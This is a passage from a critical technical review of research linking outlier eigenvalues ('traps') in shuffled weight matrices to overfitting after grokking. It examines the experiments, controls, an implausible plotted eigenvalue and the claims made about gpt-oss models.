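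The two nonzero margins in the table measure different things. For modular addition, 1.55 is the spread among the eight matrices, not the variation between training runs. For the digit classifier, the papers mention several random seeds but do not say how many the average includes. A spread of 5.6 around a mean of 7.5 suggests that the trap count varied widely.

In the third experiment, an eight-layer GPT-2-style model learned facts from an artificial knowledge graph with 2,000 entities and 200 relations. From two facts such as "A is related to B" and "B is related to C", it had to infer how A and C were related. The training data contained about 40,000 basic facts and 480,000 inferred ones, and the test used inferred facts that the model had not seen. After 1.5 million steps, Prakash and Martin observed the same sequence of memorization, generalization and decline, with traps appearing near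 the point where test loss was lowest. They plot the trap counts for each layer but do not tabulate them.

### What changed in the addition network

*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* also examined how the addition network represented numbers. Networks that learn modular addition often encode each number using a few waves of different frequencies. At peak accuracy, six frequencies accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the network's embedding matrix, which converts numbers into vectors. After the collapse, they accounted for only 12 per cent, with the rest spread across the other frequencies.

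Extreme weights could explain both this and the traps. Each row of the embedding matrix belongs to one number, so a single very large weight is a spike at one number, with its energy spread equally over all frequencies. A few such weights would obscure the six useful frequencies and would remain after a shuffle. In a 128 × 114 matrix, a weight of about 11σ is enough to produce an outlier. The paper does not test this explanation, but zeroing the largest embedding weights and measuring the frequencies again would test it.

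The six useful frequencies accounted for about 89 per cent of the variation in the attention keys at peak accuracy but only 14 per cent after the collapse, much the same as in the embedding. They were still the six strongest frequencies, but only by a small margin. These figures do not support the paper's argument that the collapse did not start in the attention mechanism, since that argument relies on the keys having remained "tightly supported" on the six frequencies.

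### Weight decay, seeds and repeated shuffles

Prakash and Martin repeated the digit experiment with a weight decay of 0.01. The late decline was much milder, and test accuracy stayed near its peak after slipping slightly. The first layer had two traps instead of 7.5 on average, and the second still had one. They conclude that the trap count reflects how severe the overfitting is as well as when it begins.

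The same result can also count against the test. The network with weight decay had three traps in its hidden layers while its test accuracy was close to its best, so someone who saw only the weights would have wrongly concluded that it was overfitting, or at least greatly overestimated how much. Weight decay also shrinks weights throughout the network, which could explain both the fewer traps and the better accuracy. At this setting, it would take about 140,000 steps to halve a weight that received no gradient, and the run lasted 10 million steps.

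The check on random seeds is only qualitative. According to the May 2026 paper, the collapse began at somewhat different times in different runs, but always after the network had generalized and when the first clear traps appeared. The paper does not give the number of seeds or the counts for each one. The counts stayed stable under repeated shuffling, which rules out a lucky permutation but doesn't show whether the link with accuracy holds in other networks.

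### The control for weight scale

Prakash and Martin changed the overall scale of the digit classifier's weights and found that traps still appeared only in the last phase. They did this to rule out the possibility that traps are just a sign of large weights, since weights grow during long training.

If the rescaling multiplied all the weights of each saved network by a constant, the trap count could not have changed, whatever the traps mean. Multiplying W by c multiplies every eigenvalue by c², along with the fitted variance, the bulk edge and the allowance for random fluctuation. The same eigenvalues are therefore above the threshold before and after rescaling.

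They seem to have trained a new network from a different starting scale instead. The phases begin at different times from those in the main experiment, and the February paper refers to setting a rescaling factor to 4. However, the weight norm reported before grokking, 17.5, does not fit that factor. PyTorch's default weights for this network have a norm of about 11.7, so multiplying them by 4 would give about 47. A new training run would be a useful replication, but it would not separate the effects of traps from those of weight size.

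| Perturbed digit classifier | Before grokking | Grokking | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| Test accuracy | 49% | 89% | 62% |
| Weight norm | 17.5 | 16.8 | 27.6 ± 8.4 |
| Average traps per layer | 0 | 0 | 4.56 |

In this table, the weight norm rises by almost two thirds in the last phase, which separates that phase from the other two on average, although Prakash and Martin write that the norm does not distinguish the phases. The norm is noisier than the trap count but much simpler to calculate. The first phase is a poor comparison here because the network had not yet fitted its training data.

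The average of 4.56 traps includes the output layer, which has 5.5. That layer has ten outputs and therefore only ten eigenvalues, so more than half count as outliers. A curve fitted to the remaining four or five cannot reliably define a bulk edge. Without the output layer, the average is about 4.1, and almost all of those traps are in the first layer.

### Why a trap might harm generalization

Prakash and Martin explain the connection through self-averaging, a term from physics. A quantity self-averages if its value in one large sample is close to its average over many samples. They write the variance of a quantity A as

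Var(A) = Σₖ λₖ (b·vₖ)²,

where λₖ and vₖ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a covariance matrix, and b describes how strongly A responds to each coordinate. If one eigenvalue is enormous and b overlaps with its eigenvector, a single term dominates the sum and the variance stays large. A network whose error behaved like this could do well on one sample of data and badly on another.

The formula is correct, but the argument is missing a step. Generalization depends on how the network's errors vary from one input to another, and the relevant covariance matrix is that of the losses on different inputs. A trap is an eigenvalue of a shuffled weight matrix, and Prakash and Martin do not derive one matrix from the other. Until someone maps the trap back to the original layer, its overlap with anything the network computes is also unknown.

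They acknowledge that the theory does not predict the direction of the effect. Traps concentrated on a few coordinates and traps spread over many can each be useful, harmful or irrelevant. Localization was also a weak predictor of which traps mattered, so they used a direct test.

### Replacing a trap with random numbers

To test a trap, Prakash and Martin map it back to the original layer and replace its direction with a random vector. They then compute the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the network's output probabilities before and after the replacement. The test needs no real data, because the digit classifier receives random Gaussian inputs and the transformers receive random token sequences.

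They then compared each trap's score with the change in real test accuracy, using three late checkpoints each of the digit classifier and the addition network, and one layer of the GPT-2-style model. Within each network, traps with larger scores tended to have larger effects on accuracy. The random inputs therefore helped identify which traps the network depended on.

Prakash and Martin call a trap harmful if replacing it changes the outputs and "improves or hurts the test accuracy", and benign if the effect on accuracy is negligible. "Influential" would be a better word than "harmful", because the definition includes traps that help the network. Suppose replacing one trap raises accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent, and replacing another lowers it from 60 to 50. Both count as harmful under the definition, but only the first was reducing accuracy, and the network needed whatever the second contained.

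The divergence cannot separate the two cases either, because it is never negative and is calculated without the correct answers. Someone without test data could use it to find influential traps, but not to tell whether removing them would improve the network.

Most of the replacements either lowered test accuracy further, often along with training accuracy, or had a very small effect that was sometimes positive. If traps were the main cause of the collapse, removing them should usually restore some of the lost accuracy. Prakash and Martin suggest that removing a trap also removes correlations that the network had learned. This is possible, but it means that the experiment cannot show that the traps did the damage. They also found that a localized trap usually came back when training continued, so the traps may be a by-product of a longer-lasting feature of the training.

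The paper does not describe replacing an equally strong direction unrelated to a trap, which would be a useful comparison. Any strong direction in a trained layer may affect the outputs, so without this comparison it is unclear whether traps are special.

The size of the score also depends on how the network was trained, so scores from different networks are not comparable. The digit classifier was trained to output 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. A softmax converts such outputs into a probability of only 23 per cent for the chosen digit and 8.5 per cent for each of the others. Even if a replacement changed the chosen digit on every input, the divergence would be about 0.035, against a maximum of 0.69. Prakash and Martin recommend using the score only within one model.

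### The network that kept predicting 5

The best evidence that a trap can cause a specific error comes from the digit classifier. After the collapse, Prakash and Martin shuffled the pixels within each test image, which removes the shape of the digit but keeps the overall brightness. The network assigned most of these images to a few classes, especially 5. When given random noise with the same mean and variance as the images, it predicted 5 almost every time, with nearly constant confidence. They infer that the network had come to depend on the overall magnitude of the input instead of its shape.

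On ordinary test images, the network also predicted 5 too often. Replacing one trap direction in the first layer with random numbers substantially reduced this bias. The direction was therefore involved in a real error, although the paper does not report how much overall accuracy improved.

The tests with noise are harder to interpret. A digit classifier has to choose a digit even when the input contains none, and a good one might also assign most noise inputs to a single class. Running the same test on the network at its peak would show whether the preference for 5 developed during the collapse, but the paper reports these tests only for the collapsed network.

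### Traps in gpt-oss

Prakash and Martin also counted traps in gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two language models whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025. They plot the number in each layer, describe the total as large, and suggest on this basis that large language models may be overfitting their training data in potentially harmful ways. The February paper had already flagged the two models because unusually many of their layers had an α below 2.

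The counts do not establish overfitting. The paper does not compare either model's performance on training text with its performance on comparable new text. It also does not screen any other language models, so we cannot tell whether these counts are unusual. Large enough super weights, or a small shift in the mean, could produce traps in a good model too.

The replacement test needs only random tokens, so Prakash and Martin could have run it on gpt-oss, but they do not report doing so. It would have shown whether the models depend on the traps, but not whether the traps make the models worse. Prakash and Martin describe the screening as suggestive and accept that it does not prove harmful overfitting.

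### An outlier that is too large

The plots of shuffled spectra in all three papers by Prakash and Martin show a trap near 10^6.5, or about 3.2 million. According to the captions, it appears in the second layer of the digit classifier, a 200 × 200 matrix, just before the collapse and again at the end of training.

No eigenvalue of X can exceed ‖W‖²/N, where ‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm of W. With N = 200, an eigenvalue of 3.2 million would require a norm of at least 25,000. The February paper lists −4.68 as the most extreme weight for this layer late in training. Even if all 40,000 weights had that magnitude, the norm would be only 936. The mismatch remains if the plot shows the first layer instead. The norm would then have to be about 50,000, but 156,800 weights with the magnitude of the most extreme one listed, −14.78, would give about 5,900.

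The software probably rescaled the matrix first, since the fitted σ for the plotted bulk is about 0.99, while the layer's initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.33. But if all the weights together have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean near zero, the eigenvalues of X add up to only about 200. Leaving out the division by N raises the limit to 40,000, which is still far too small.

Scaling the matrix by the spread of its ordinary weights alone would allow larger outliers, but a single weight would have to be about 25,000 times the standard deviation of the others to produce this eigenvalue. If that weight were −4.68, the standard deviation of the others would have had to shrink from 0.33 to about 0.0002. Nothing else in the papers suggests such a change, and they report that the total weight norm grew during training.

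The most likely explanation is an axis error or a difference in scale between the bulk and the outliers. For comparison, the largest first-layer weight is about 90 times the layer's initial standard deviation and should produce an outlier near 11.5 when σ = 1.

The trap counts could still be correct, because they depend only on whether an eigenvalue exceeds an edge measured on the same scale. Claims about the size of traps are less secure. Prakash and Martin write in their abstract for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference that traps grow in number and scale as test accuracy falls. The outliers' positions would need to be recalculated before anyone could rely on the claim about scale.

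### How well traps track overfitting

The strongest argument for the test is that it distinguishes the phase before grokking from the phase after the collapse. In both, a network can have perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy, but traps appear only after the collapse. The same pattern appears in image classification, arithmetic and inference from facts.

But a network that has memorized its training data and has not yet generalized has no traps, even though it is a textbook case of overfitting. Prakash and Martin treat this phase before grokking as a negative control, and they say that they do not claim every form of overfitting must produce traps. The test can therefore detect only overfitting that develops after a network has generalized, so someone who finds no traps in an unfamiliar model cannot conclude that it generalizes well.

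Training time is another possible explanation for the difference. In the digit experiment, the checkpoint before grokking came after 100,000 steps and the final one after 10 million. Extreme weights might accumulate during any very long run, whether or not test accuracy falls. The run with weight decay is some evidence for this, since it developed traps with little loss of accuracy. A better comparison would include many networks trained for the same length of time, only some of which had collapsed.

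Comparing traps with simpler measurements of the same weights would also help. Prakash and Martin tested the weight norm, the entropy of the weights, the share of inactive neurons and the sensitivity of the outputs to deleted weights, and concluded that none clearly identified the collapse. They did not count the weights above the single-entry threshold. If extreme weights cause the traps, this count should give almost the same signal.

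The three papers by Prakash and Martin all report the same digit experiment, including the same average of 7.5 traps, and the last two share the modular-addition results, so they are not three separate confirmations. Martin's November 2026 paper shows the digit experiment again. Martin also co-wrote the SETOL paper and maintains the software that counts the traps. No independent group appears to have published a replication of the link between traps and falling test accuracy, or a study of whether trap counts predict test accuracy across ordinary trained models.

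Both papers acknowledge much of this. The June 2025 paper warned that its results came from one network and a small part of MNIST. In May 2026, Prakash and Martin wrote that three experiments could not cover the range of architectures, datasets and optimizers, and that nobody should use trap counts as universal scores of quality or safety without further tests. Yet in the next paragraph they suggest that regulators could use traps as an unbiased gauge of a model's safety, which their experiments do not support.

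They propose to monitor traps during training and test whether suppressing the harmful ones preserves what the network has learned. This would be a much stronger test of cause and effect than removing traps afterwards. For example, one could repeat the digit experiment while capping every weight just below the size that produces an outlier. If test accuracy still collapsed without any traps, extreme weights would not be necessary for the collapse. If it stayed high, the cap would have prevented the collapse, and a run with a looser cap could show whether the outlier threshold has any special importance.
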